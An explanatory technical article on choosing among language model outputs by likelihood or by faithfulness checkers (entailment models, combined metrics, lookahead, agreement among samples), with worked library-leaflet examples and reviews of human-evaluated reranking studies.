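# Selecting language model outputs by a faithfulness score, and the risk of optimising the checker

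## Likelihood, faithfulness and truth

A language model is a computer system that generates text piece by piece, following statistical patterns in the text it was trained on. Running it several times on the same prompt usually produces several different outputs, called candidates. One way to choose among them is to keep the candidate to which the model assigns the highest probability. Another is to use a second system that estimates how well a source document or other evidence supports each candidate, and to keep the one with the best support. Researchers call this reranking, and they use it to filter out hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported.

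### How a model produces candidates

Models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. At each position the model computes a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that the model's output is this whole set of probabilities, not a single "best" token. Picking a token is a separate step called decoding.

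The probability of a complete output y for a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Products of hundreds of numbers below one become tiny, so in practice people add logarithms:

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + log P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

This sum is the usual way to give an output's likelihood.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every position, which may not produce the most probable text. Suppose "The" has probability 0.6 as a first token and "A" has 0.4, but the best continuation after "The" has probability 0.3 and the best one after "A" has 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with "The", ends with a text of probability 0.18, and misses one of probability 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several unfinished texts at once. With a beam width of five, it extends each of five texts by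 every token in the vocabulary, keeps the five most probable results, and repeats until the best one is complete. Both methods always return the same output for the same prompt (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025).

Random sampling draws each token according to the model's probabilities. Without adjustment, this goes wrong in long texts. Aboulalaâ calculates that if implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each position, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to include at least one, and the model then continues from the mistake. Developers therefore adjust the probabilities. Temperature, written T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so a value below 1 favours the more probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95. According to Aboulalaâ, conversational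 systems in 2026 normally use both methods together and have dropped beam search.

Greedy decoding produces one candidate, so getting more requires changing the prompt or the model. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) changed the model in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, choosing among summaries from four systems. Beam search can return every text in its final beam, but these tend to be near-copies. Sampling can produce as many candidates as the available compute allows.

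### Why the likeliest output can be wrong

Maximising likelihood fails badly when the search finds a model's single most probable output. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search that always finds this output for a translation model. For 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences, it was empty. The exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, while an ordinary beam search of width ten scored 30.3. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, ran a similar search on LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose language model. The most probable output was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts, compared with 16% and 7.7% for two versions tuned to follow instructions.

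Yoshida and colleagues show that this can happen even to a model with no faults. The probability of a good answer is divided among many wordings, while the empty answer has only one form. Say a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a share ε of the training examples has one of ten junk outputs in place of a translation. Each good translation then has probability (1 − ε)/20 and each junk output ε/10, so junk becomes the likeliest output once ε exceeds one third. The abstract of a scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ good versions, in which case junk becomes the likeliest output once ε exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰.

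The everyday problem with likelihood is that it combines several qualities in a single number. One is fluency. "The library opened in 1925" will normally score higher than "It was in 1925 that the library first let readers in", though both make the same claim. Another is fit to the prompt, so an answer on the right topic and in the right format scores well whatever date it gives. A third is frequency in the training data. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that a model recalls it correctly. How probable a text is can affect accuracy even in tasks where it should not matter. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher with 51% accuracy when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when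 it was an improbable string of words. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tendency persisted in o1, an early reasoning model.

Language models are least reliable on rare facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyse facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the data contain no errors. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates, so no reranking method could have selected a correct answer from that set.

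A model may also fail to prefer correct answers when the errors in its training data follow a consistent rule. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment put 59.0% of the probability on the correct solution, compared with 50% for a model that only copied frequencies. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the figure was 48.8%, showing no preference for the correct solution. Training with one other false rule did produce a preference for the correct answer, so consistency alone does not determine the result.

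For reranking, the most telling evidence comes from comparing candidates for the same prompt. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) made this comparison with open models of up to 8 billion parameters on six benchmarks, drawing 32 answers per prompt. Across different prompts, higher likelihood often went with correct answers, especially in models trained further after the first stage. Within one prompt, the correlation was spread evenly around zero, except on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, where it was positive on average. So likelihood gives some idea of which questions a model can answer correctly but helps very little in choosing among its answers to one question. Much larger models may behave differently, since the correlation grew with the share of correct answers, but the result is a good reason to look for another score.

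### Support, truth and relevance

A statement is faithful if a given source supports it, even if the source is wrong. It is factually accurate if it agrees with the world, and the source need not contain the fact. It is relevant if it addresses the prompt.

Suppose someone asks a model for a short history of a town library and supplies a leaflet. The leaflet says only that a local architect designed the library, that it opened in 1952, and that it closes on Mondays. The year is a misprint for 1925, and the leaflet leaves out a fire in 1961. The model's answer makes four claims.

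| Claim in the answer | Case | Supported by the leaflet | True | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A local architect designed the library. | Supported and true | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It opened in 1952. | Supported but false | Yes | No | Yes |
| A fire damaged it in 1961. | Unsupported but true | No | Yes | Yes |
| It closes on Mondays. | Supported but beside the point | Yes | Yes | No |

Short statements like these, each carrying one piece of information, are called atomic claims. An answer's claim precision is the share of its atomic claims that an automatic system marks as supported, which here is three out of four. Deleting the sentence about the fire raises the score to 100%, but the answer still contains a wrong date and has lost a piece of real history. The sentence about Mondays is a filler claim, which raises the score without adding anything the person asked for.

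Researchers define "faithfulness" and "factuality" differently. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, use "faithfulness" for consistency with the input in tasks such as summarising, but for agreement with world knowledge in tasks such as writing a news article. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, call both qualities factuality, one with respect to a given context and the other with respect to the world. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) surveys definitions, including a proposal to use "factuality" only for cases that need an outside authority. A reported "factuality gain" could therefore be an improvement in either quality, and readers have to check which.

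Relevance gets less attention than the other two and is the easiest to lose. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. One reply was that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The financial report supports the whole reply, but the reply is useless because it gives no reasons. The benchmark disqualifies such replies before it counts accuracy, because short and evasive answers would otherwise score well.

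### Entailment and its three labels

Many systems for scoring faithfulness use entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An entailment model compares a claim with the source and estimates whether the claim is entailed, contradicted or neutral. Given the leaflet, "The library is shut on Mondays" is entailed, "The library opens every day" is contradicted, and "A fire damaged the library in 1961" is neutral, because the leaflet neither supports nor contradicts it. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (Jing, Billa and Godbout, 2024) describes classifiers that merge the last two labels into "non-entailment".

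People read a summary as a report of its source, so a neutral sentence, which the source neither supports nor contradicts, misleads them about what the source contains even when it is true. Readers also cannot confirm such a sentence from the source, and often it is false. In a study by Maynez and colleagues, trained annotators examined machine summaries of 500 BBC articles and found that more than 90% of the additions the articles did not support were wrong. Li and colleagues report a much lower error rate from later work, where more than half of the names and other entities that summarising systems added were correct. The two counts use different units. Maynez's annotators judged whole summary sentences, so one wrong detail made a sentence count as wrong, while the later figure counts individual entities.

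Maynez and colleagues defend additions that are true and useful. A rule that allowed only what the article supports would reject most of the summaries that BBC journalists had written. Annotators marked at least one word as unsupported in 76.9% of them, mostly because the journalists drew on background knowledge. An entailment model also scored the journalists below the best machine system, labelling 32.8% of their summaries as entailed by the article, against 41.8% of the system's. The researchers had trained the model on pairs of single sentences, so its labels for whole articles are rough.

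### The checker as a proxy

A checker is an automatic system that scores faithfulness or factual accuracy. It can be an entailment model, a trained classifier or a language model prompted to act as a judge. Its score is a proxy for a target quality, such as real support in the source. In the BBC study, the entailment score was the best proxy available but still a loose one, with a rank correlation of 0.43 with people's judgements of faithfulness and 0.26 with their judgements of factual accuracy. Measures of word overlap stayed below 0.2 on both.

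If the score tracks faithfulness only loosely, that does little harm while people use it only to measure outputs. Selecting outputs by the score is riskier because it favours whatever scores high, including outputs that score high by mistake. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a reliable guide to what it stood for once people start optimising it. Maynez and colleagues wrote that the entailment score "can easily be gamed", since a document always entails its own first sentence. A system that always copied out that sentence would get a perfect score while summarising very little of the document.

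### Who or what measured the gain

When a study reports that selection helped, it therefore matters whether the improvement was measured by the checker that made the selection, by another checker, by people, or against a known right answer.

Picking the output that a checker scores highest almost always raises the average score from that checker. Keeping the highest of four die rolls likewise raises the average from 3.5 to about 5.2 without changing the die. A higher checker score shows that the candidates differed in score and that the selection ran as intended. It is evidence about accuracy only if the score has been shown separately to track accuracy among candidates of this kind.

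A second checker that took no part in the selection gives better evidence of improvement. If its score rises too, the gain is more than noise specific to the first checker. The two may still miss the same errors, particularly if both are language models with similar training. Jacovi and colleagues tested three judge models from 2024 on 402 responses that people had labelled. Even with the best of seven prompts for each judge, the judges accepted between 32% and 56% of the responses that people had marked as inaccurate. At those rates, two judges could easily accept the same errors. The researchers' benchmark averages the three judges' scores, partly because models tend to favour their own outputs.

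People can judge faithfulness directly by comparing a text with its source. Human evaluation is slow and expensive, which keeps samples small, and the result depends on what researchers ask the annotators. Maynez's annotators first compared summaries with the article alone, then judged truth in a separate task where they could use Wikipedia and Google Search. A word counted as unsupported only when all three annotators marked it, and a looser rule would have produced a higher rate. A human judgement of faithfulness does not cover factual accuracy unless the annotators also looked beyond the source.

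Comparing outputs with a known right answer, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, is the clearest test of correctness, and it let Zenn and Geiping test likelihood without relying on a checker. It works best for short answers. To grade longer responses about images, Cheng and colleagues have a judge model compare each one with a list of facts that people wrote, so this method does rely on a checker, whose scores for completeness had a rank correlation of 0.64 with human ratings. The right answers also need a trusted source, and for their questions on world knowledge Cheng and colleagues use Wikipedia. Kalai and colleagues argue that giving one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know" rewards guessing, so a higher share of right answers can come with more confident wrong ones. A right answer can also be unfaithful, as when a model reads the misprinted leaflet and correctly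 answers "1925", which the leaflet does not support.

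## How a score picks one output from many

Reranking leaves the model unchanged. A scoring system gives each candidate a number, and the program returns the candidate with the highest number. Researchers call this best-of-n when the model draws its n candidates independently.

The choice depends only on how the scores rank the candidates for a given prompt. A checker that scores every text 0.2 too high therefore selects the same outputs as an accurate one. If several candidates tie for the top score, the choice among them is random. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four responses, the best of which has a true quality of 0.90. If a judge model gives all four the top score, the selected response has an expected quality of about 0.74.

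Likelihood is the usual baseline. A plain sum of log-probabilities falls with every added token and so favours short texts, which is why many researchers divide it by length. *REWIND* (2026) draws ten responses at temperature 1 and keeps the one with the highest average:

ℓ = (1/L) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

q is the prompt and L is the number of tokens in the response. The calculation uses the model's probabilities before any adjustment for sampling, and leaves out empty responses.

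### Entailment, sentence by sentence

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, replaced likelihood with an entailment score. Their program compares each sentence of a candidate summary with every sentence of the source and keeps the highest entailment probability it finds. It then averages these values over the summary:

σ(S) = (1/n) · Σⱼ max N(d, sⱼ), with the maximum taken over all source sentences d

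N(d, sⱼ) is the probability that source sentence d entails sⱼ, the j-th of the summary's n sentences. The formula uses a maximum because one supporting source sentence is enough, and an average because the source should support every sentence of the summary. The candidates are the texts, up to 100, left in the final beam of a beam search.

This example returns to the library leaflet, with its three facts now in three separate sentences. A model asked for a short history of the library produces the candidates below. All the numbers are invented.

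| Candidate | Text | Log-probability | Sentence scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A local architect designed the library. A fire damaged it in 1961. | −8.1 | 0.95, 0.30 | 0.625 |
| B | The library is the work of a local architect. It opened in 1952. | −9.4 | 0.92, 0.88 | 0.90 |
| C | The library closes on Mondays. | −10.2 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

To score C, the entailment model compares C's sentence with each sentence of the leaflet. If it returns 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97, the program keeps the highest, 0.97.

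Likelihood picks A, which is about eight times as probable as C. The entailment score ranks A last because the leaflet does not mention a fire, and it picks C. But C contains half as much information as B, none of it about the library's history. A person who wanted a faithful answer to the request would have chosen B despite the misprinted date.

### What averaging rewards

C wins because an average does not measure how much information a text contains. Deleting any sentence that scores below the average raises the average. B would go from 0.90 to 0.92 without its second sentence, even though that sentence's score of 0.88 is good. Repeated deletion always ends with the single best-supported sentence, so short candidates have an advantage unrelated to accuracy.

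Long candidates can benefit in a different way, because well-supported sentences dilute an error. Nine sentences at 0.97 and one at 0.05 average 0.878, which is higher than the average for ten sentences that all score 0.87. Falke and colleagues used a stricter standard in their human evaluation, counting a whole summary as incorrect if it contained one incorrect sentence. Selecting by average score can therefore pick a summary that their annotators would reject.

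Other ways of combining the sentence scores have their own problems. Using the lowest sentence score would expose the error in the padded text, but it would still pick C, with 0.97 against 0.88 for B. Multiplying the scores would also pick C and would penalise every added sentence. Adding them would pick B, with 1.80 against 0.97 for C, but any extra sentence would raise the total, including filler. How much an answer should contain depends on the prompt, which none of these formulas takes into account.

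Taking the maximum over source sentences can also penalise a summary sentence that combines facts from several of them. "The library, the work of a local architect, opened in 1952" draws on two sentences of the leaflet. Neither entails it alone, so it could score poorly despite having full support. A sentence that stays close to one source sentence scores better, sometimes even when it garbles the meaning. In one of Falke's examples, an article reported that a house built for a former Australian prime minister had opened for inspection a day after his death. A summary sentence stated that the house "was built for inspection". All five entailment models the researchers tried gave this sentence a probability of at least 96%, and four scored it above a correct alternative.

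A newer design avoids the pairing of sentences. In *Improving JEV Entailment Reranking with Span Readouts and Selective Adaptation* (2026), the checker receives the whole premise and one candidate answer per request. It computes a score z for each of the three labels, and the program ranks candidates by the probability of entailment:

p(entailment) = exp(z_E) / (exp(z_E) + exp(z_N) + exp(z_C))

The subscripts stand for entailment, neutral and contradiction. Using the probability instead of the winning label separates candidates that would otherwise tie. For example, two candidates with entailment probabilities of 0.55 and 0.97 would both be labelled "entailed".

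### Combining several checkers

*Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) combines four checkers to avoid favouring candidates that score well only because of one checker's weaknesses. FactCC is a classifier trained to recognise summaries inconsistent with their source. DAE checks for errors in the grammatical relations between words, such as who did what to whom. BS-Fact measures how closely the words of a summary match those of the source in meaning. QuestEval generates questions and compares the answers found in the summary with those found in the source.

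The researchers fitted a linear regression to human judgements of faithfulness, which produced this score:

−1.91 + 0.29 × FactCC − 0.29 × DAE + 1.97 × BS-Fact + 0.94 × QuestEval

DAE has a negative weight because it counts errors. BS-Fact varies little, so its large weight does not make it dominate the score. Across the decoding methods the researchers compared on one set of news articles, the average BS-Fact score ranged from 0.918 to 0.953, while the average FactCC score ranged from 0.541 to 0.917. After weighting, these ranges span about 0.07 for BS-Fact and 0.11 for FactCC.

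When the scores of four checkers are combined, a bad summary has to score well on several of them to be selected. The protection this gives depends on whether the checkers make different mistakes. If they all overrate text that reuses the source's words, combining them does not fix that. Once all four have been used to select a summary, none of them can serve as an independent measure of the improvement.

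### Looking ahead to the full text

Reranking cannot repair an error that appears in every candidate. Wan, Liu and colleagues also brought the checker into the generation itself, with a method called lookahead. It scores each possible next token yₜ as follows:

f(yₜ) = log P(y₁ … yₜ | x) + w · max h(y₁ … yₜ₊ₗ, x)

The first term is the log-probability of the text so far, including the new token, given the source x. In the second term, h is the checker's score for the text after l more tokens, and w is the weight given to that score. The program takes the maximum over the continuations it has projected.

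In practice, the program takes the five most probable next tokens and completes the summary from each by greedy decoding. This gives one continuation per token, so the maximum has no effect. BS-Fact scores the five complete summaries, and the program adds the weighted scores to the log-probabilities. It keeps the token with the highest total, discards the projected endings and moves on to the next position. With beam search, it does this for every unfinished text in the beam.

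The weight was 25 for one set of news articles and 55 for the other. In an invented example with a weight of 55, one token brings the log-probability to −2.0 and leads to a summary scoring 0.88, while another brings it to −2.7 and leads to a summary scoring 0.91. The totals are 46.40 and 47.35, so the second token ranks higher although it is about half as probable. At this weight, a difference of 0.01 in the checker's score offsets a 1.7-fold difference in probability. The researchers tried weights from 5 to 55, so the second set's weight was the highest they tried. They chose the weights using an average that included measures of general summary quality, to avoid optimising for faithfulness alone.

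The program projects the full summary because the checkers were built for complete texts. Applying BS-Fact directly to the unfinished text improved the results very little.

### Checking unfinished text

Lookahead can lower a token's score because of an error that comes later. Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) point out in *PrefixNLI* that a low score for the projected summary does not show whether the mistake is in the text written so far or only in the projected ending. A faithful beginning may then be rejected because of words the model might never have written.

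Their alternative requires a definition of entailment for unfinished text. A source entails an unfinished text if it entails some sensible completion of that text. By this definition, the leaflet entails "The library opened in", which could continue with "1952", but not "A fire damaged the library in", which already contains an unsupported claim.

To train a checker for this task, the researchers started from summaries in which the first unsupported phrase was marked. They labelled every beginning of a summary that stops before the phrase as entailment, and every beginning that includes the whole phrase as non-entailment. They left out beginnings that stop partway through the phrase, because the right label is unclear. The checker is a small language model with one billion parameters.

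During generation, the checker estimates the probability p that the source entails the text with a given next token added. If p is below 0.5, the program lowers the token's score, which the model will later convert into a probability:

new score = old score + 5 · log(p / (1 − p))

At p = 0.45, the penalty cuts the token's weight relative to unpenalised tokens to about a third. At p = 0.3 the weight falls to about one seventieth, and at p = 0.1 to less than one fifty-thousandth. Above 0.5 there is no penalty. The researchers first tried rewarding high values as well, but the summaries became visibly worse. The one-sided rule also puts less optimisation pressure on the checker than ordinary reranking does. A token with p = 0.99 gains no advantage over one with p = 0.6, so the program does not search for the text that the checker scores highest.

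Wu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Synchronous Faithfulness Monitoring for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, wait until the end of each sentence before checking. Their system, SynCheck, was designed for answers based on retrieved documents and combines four kinds of evidence:

- the probabilities of the sentence's tokens, since low values can indicate missing knowledge
- the model's uncertainty while it wrote the sentence
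- the influence of the documents, which the system measures by comparing the model's predictions with and without them
- a separate checker's estimate of whether the sentence agrees with the documents

A small classifier, trained on labelled sentences, turns this evidence into one faithfulness score. The model writes by greedy decoding until a sentence scores below 0.7. The program deletes that sentence and switches to a search that keeps two versions of the answer. It samples three possible next sentences for each version, discards any that score below 0.85, and keeps the two extended versions with the highest average score.

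Averaging does not favour the shorter version here, because the competing versions grow one sentence at a time. The stopping rule favours short answers, because generation ends as soon as one version is complete or when none of the proposed sentences reaches 0.85. With Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, answers contained 6.3 separate statements on average, compared with 9.8 under greedy decoding. The thresholds bound the checker's score for each sentence, so a sentence that the checker misjudges can still get through. Wu and colleagues describe them more strongly, as a way to bound the faithfulness of each sentence.

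### Agreement among the samples

All the methods so far except likelihood need a source. When there is none, a program can compare the candidates with one another, on the theory that what a model has learned will recur across samples, while its guesses will vary.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, call their version certainty-based response ranking. They sample 5, 10 or 20 responses and use an entailment model to estimate how far each response and each of the others support one another. A response's agreement score is the sum of these probabilities:

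AS(sᵢ) = Σⱼ Entailment(sᵢ, sⱼ)

Suppose five answers about the library give its opening year as 1952, 1952, 1952, 1925 and 1961. With a perfect entailment model, each "1952" answer gets two points, one from each of the other two, and the 1925 and 1961 answers get none, so the program returns 1952.

The dialogue systems in this study had a source text, but the agreement score does not use it. The researchers also ranked responses by average log-probability, as *REWIND* does. According to an automatic classifier, this simpler score selected more faithful responses than the agreement score did in 23 of 24 comparisons with sampled responses. Zenn and Geiping found almost no benefit from likelihood, but they tested whether answers were correct. This study tested whether a supplied text supported the responses.

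*Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (Malon and Zhu, 2024) measures agreement by shared words instead of entailment. Its method, Sample & Select, samples five versions of the next sentence. For each word in a version, it counts how many of the sampled sentences contain that word, then adds the version with the highest average count to the answer. The model then writes five versions of the following sentence, continuing from the chosen one. A simple grammar check removes versions that lack a subject or a verb.

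Counting words takes almost no compute, but it is a crude measure of meaning. "It opened in 1952" and "It opened in 1925" share three of their four words, so they get similar scores although they contradict each other. When two sentences make the same claim in different words, their agreement adds little to their scores. An entailment model can handle both cases, but it requires many more calls.

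These are versions of minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older method that selects the sample most similar, on average, to the others. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes the selected sample as the most central point in the set. A related method groups the samples by meaning and returns a representative of the largest group. These methods work only if the samples differ in useful ways. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) reports that, on open-ended text, such methods did no better than returning a single sample.

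For short answers, the simplest way to select by agreement is a majority vote, but this often misses a correct answer that only a minority of samples contain. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, trained a small ranking model to find more of these correct answers. The model's inputs are how common an answer is, how close it is in meaning to the other answers, how long it is, and how coherent and similar the reasoning behind it is across samples. On one set of questions about little-known subjects, the model did better with 18 samples than a majority vote did with 99.

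### Why a shared misconception passes

Agreement shows what a model tends to repeat, which is evidence of truth only if the model's errors vary more than its correct answers do. In the library example, the misprinted year might have spread from the leaflet to several websites and then into the training data. The model would then repeat 1952, and the one sample with the correct year would be outvoted. A true detail that only one sample mentions, such as the fire, is at a disadvantage for the same reason.

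*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies the extreme case, in which a model's greedy answer and 15 further samples are all the same wrong answer. In two families of open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made about as many of these repeated errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, even though they made far fewer errors of other kinds.

The researchers tested whether semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of the samples varies, could separate wrong answers from right ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 when the errors varied from sample to sample, but between 0.36 and 0.54 when the errors repeated. Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions in the training data as a possible cause but did not test this. Krestnikov's experiments with consistent false rules, described above,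 make this explanation plausible.

When every sample shares an error, a checker with access to a reliable source could at least score them all low, so the system could decline to answer. A different model may also help. The larger Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one.

Agreement scores are more useful for detecting guesses. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. Each would have received a low agreement score, which is a good reason to distrust all of them.

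### What each method consults and costs

The table gives the settings that the researchers used. "Calls" are runs of a checker.

| Method | Evidence consulted | Text generated | Scoring work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | The model's own probabilities | 10 outputs | One run of the model per output |
| Sentence-level entailment | The source | Up to 100 outputs from one beam search | One call per pair of source and output sentences |
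| Four combined checkers | The source | 10 outputs from one beam search | Four scores per output |
| Lookahead | The source | Five projected endings per token, for each text in the beam | One call per ending |
| Penalties on unfinished text | The source | A beam of three texts | Up to 20 calls per token, for each text in the beam |
| SynCheck with search | The source and the model's internal signals | Six possible sentences per step, after the first rejection | One score per sentence |
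| Entailment-based agreement | The other samples | 5 to 20 outputs | One call per ordered pair of outputs |
| Sample & Select | The other samples | Five versions of each sentence | Word counts only |

The number of calls grows quickly. Scoring 100 three-sentence summaries against a 30-sentence article takes 9,000 comparisons, although each needs little computation from a small model. Entailment-based agreement needs 90 calls for 10 samples and 380 for 20. For a 60-token summary, lookahead writes and scores 300 endings even without beam search.

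In Wan, Liu and colleagues' tests, greedy decoding took 0.39 seconds per summary, reranking with one checker 0.77 seconds and lookahead 3 seconds. When Harary and colleagues applied lookahead to a newer model with one billion parameters, it took about 26 times as long as their own method. Their method slowed generation by a factor of up to 2.9 with that model, but only 1.4 with a model of eight billion parameters, because the checker stays the same size as the generator grows.

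When a large language model is the judge, each comparison takes a lot of computation, so the number of comparisons matters. *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (2026) describes a system that produces 17 candidates for each segment of speech and tests several ways of choosing among them. Comparing every pair once takes 136 judgements, while a knockout tournament takes 16. Choosing the candidate whose characters overlap most with those of the others takes no model calls.

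## Reranking experiments judged by people

Few studies have used people to check reranked texts against their sources, and most of those relied on generators that are weak by current standards. Their results range from no improvement to a gain of 30 percentage points. The largest gain came from a scoring model trained on people's judgements of the same kind of output.

### Entailment models on news summaries

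Falke and colleagues hired crowdworkers to judge summaries of news articles from the standard CNN/DailyMail dataset. The workers read each summary one sentence at a time beside the full article and marked every sentence as correct, incorrect or unclear. A statistical model then merged their labels, giving more weight to reliable workers. On a trial set of 50 summaries, the merged labels of nine workers agreed well with those of two annotators from the researchers' lab, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

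The researchers first tested three summarising systems from 2017 and 2018 on 100 articles. At least one sentence was incorrect in 8%, 25% and 26% of their summaries. The most accurate system also rewrote the articles least. For the reranking experiments, the researchers chose the system with the 26% error rate because its beam search produced more varied candidates.

Workers labelled five candidate summaries from a beam of 100 for each of 200 articles, or 1,000 summaries in all. In 107 cases the five included both a correct and an incorrect summary, so the choice between them mattered. The table shows the results of reranking the candidates in those cases with five entailment models. "Improved" means a correct summary replaced an incorrect one in first place, and "worsened" means the reverse.

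| Ranking | Incorrect summary in first place | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 42.1% | – | – |
| Random order | 50.7% | 16 | 26 |
| DA | 51.4% | 13 | 23 |
| SSE | 45.8% | 18 | 22 |
| ESIM | 39.3% | 23 | 20 |
| InferSent | 38.3% | 24 | 20 |
| BERT | 28.0% | 25 | 10 |

Only BERT, the one large pretrained language model in the group, made a clear difference after further training on entailment. If reranking had no real effect, a split as uneven as BERT's 25 to 10 would occur about once in 60 experiments. ESIM, an older type of neural network, had a net gain of three articles out of 107, which could easily be luck. With BERT, an incorrect summary still ranked first for 30 articles, down from 45, although every article had a correct one available.

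Falke and colleagues then used ESIM to select from all 100 candidates in the beam for each of 100 test articles. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. This is weak evidence that reranking does harm, because ESIM improved 11 summaries and worsened 14, and coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven 69% of the time. The BERT model was not available for this evaluation, so the test doesn't show whether its gain would have held up. Wan, Liu and colleagues later wrote that Falke's "best-ranking model" had made things worse. ESIM was the best of the five models at ordering pairs of sentences, but BERT was far better at reranking whole summaries.

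Accuracy on entailment benchmarks was a poor predictor of how well a model reranked. InferSent and SSE were trained on the same entailment data, and InferSent was less accurate on the benchmark for that data (70.3% against 73.7%) but better at reranking. DA scored 86.4% on its own benchmark, but its reranking was no better than a random order.

Falke and colleagues suggest two causes. The models had learned from text unlike news articles, and they tended to treat shared words as a sign of entailment. The false sentence above about a house "built for inspection" illustrates the second cause. InferSent gave it an entailment probability of 99%, but gave only 34% to the correct sentence, in which the house was built for the former prime minister. Only BERT scored the correct sentence higher, at 99% against 96% for the false one.

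### Choosing between two sentences

Falke and colleagues used the same labelled summaries to build a simpler test, which other researchers have used since. It has 373 items, each with a source sentence and two summary sentences about the same content, one correct and one incorrect. A checker passes an item if it scores the correct sentence higher. A checker that guessed would pass half the items, and crowdworkers passed 83.9%.

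Later checkers came close to the human figure by very different routes:

- Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, introduced QAGS, which compares answers drawn from the summary and from the source, much as QuestEval does.
- Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, introduced DAE, one of the four checkers that Wan, Liu and colleagues combined. It averages its estimates for the individual grammatical relations in a sentence.
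- *BARTScore* (2021) goes back to likelihood, but takes it from a separate summarising model. The score is the probability which that model assigns to the summary when it has the source as input.
- Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, asked an early version of ChatGPT which of the two sentences was more consistent with the source.

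| Checker | Correct sentence ranked higher |
|---|---|
| BERT, as trained by Falke and colleagues | 64.1% |
| ESIM | 67.6% |
| FactCC | 70.0% |
| QAGS | 72.1% |
| Share of grammatical relations also found in the source | 74.8% |
| ELECTRA, a newer entailment model | 82.0% |
| DAE | 83.6% |
| BARTScore, using a model trained on news summaries | 83.6% |
| Crowdworkers | 83.9% |
| ChatGPT | 85.2% |

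The count of shared grammatical relations, which uses no model trained to judge meaning, did better than QAGS and several entailment models. Training details also mattered a lot. Goyal and Durrett trained their own BERT entailment model and got 72.3%, eight points more than Falke's.

The differences at the top of the table are too small to interpret. With 373 items and a score near 84%, the standard error is 1.9 points, and ChatGPT's lead over the crowdworkers is five items. A bias towards the first option may also have raised ChatGPT's score if the correct sentence usually came first. Luo and colleagues' printed prompt template puts it first, but one of their worked examples puts it second.

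*Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) reports a refinement of BARTScore that beat the human figure by a large margin. The right answers in this test are merged labels from crowdworkers, so some items that people "failed" may be debatable. A checker that scores above the human level therefore does not necessarily judge faithfulness better than a careful reader.

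A high score on the pairs does not guarantee good reranking either. The test supplies the relevant source sentence and offers only two options, whereas a reranker may have to search a whole article and choose among dozens of summaries. ESIM beat BERT on the pairs but did worse than BERT on whole summaries. As Goyal and Durrett trained the ELECTRA model, its accuracy on entailment rose steadily but its accuracy on the pairs fluctuated. Its best version on the pairs outperformed DAE, but a developer who chose the version with the highest entailment accuracy would not have picked it.

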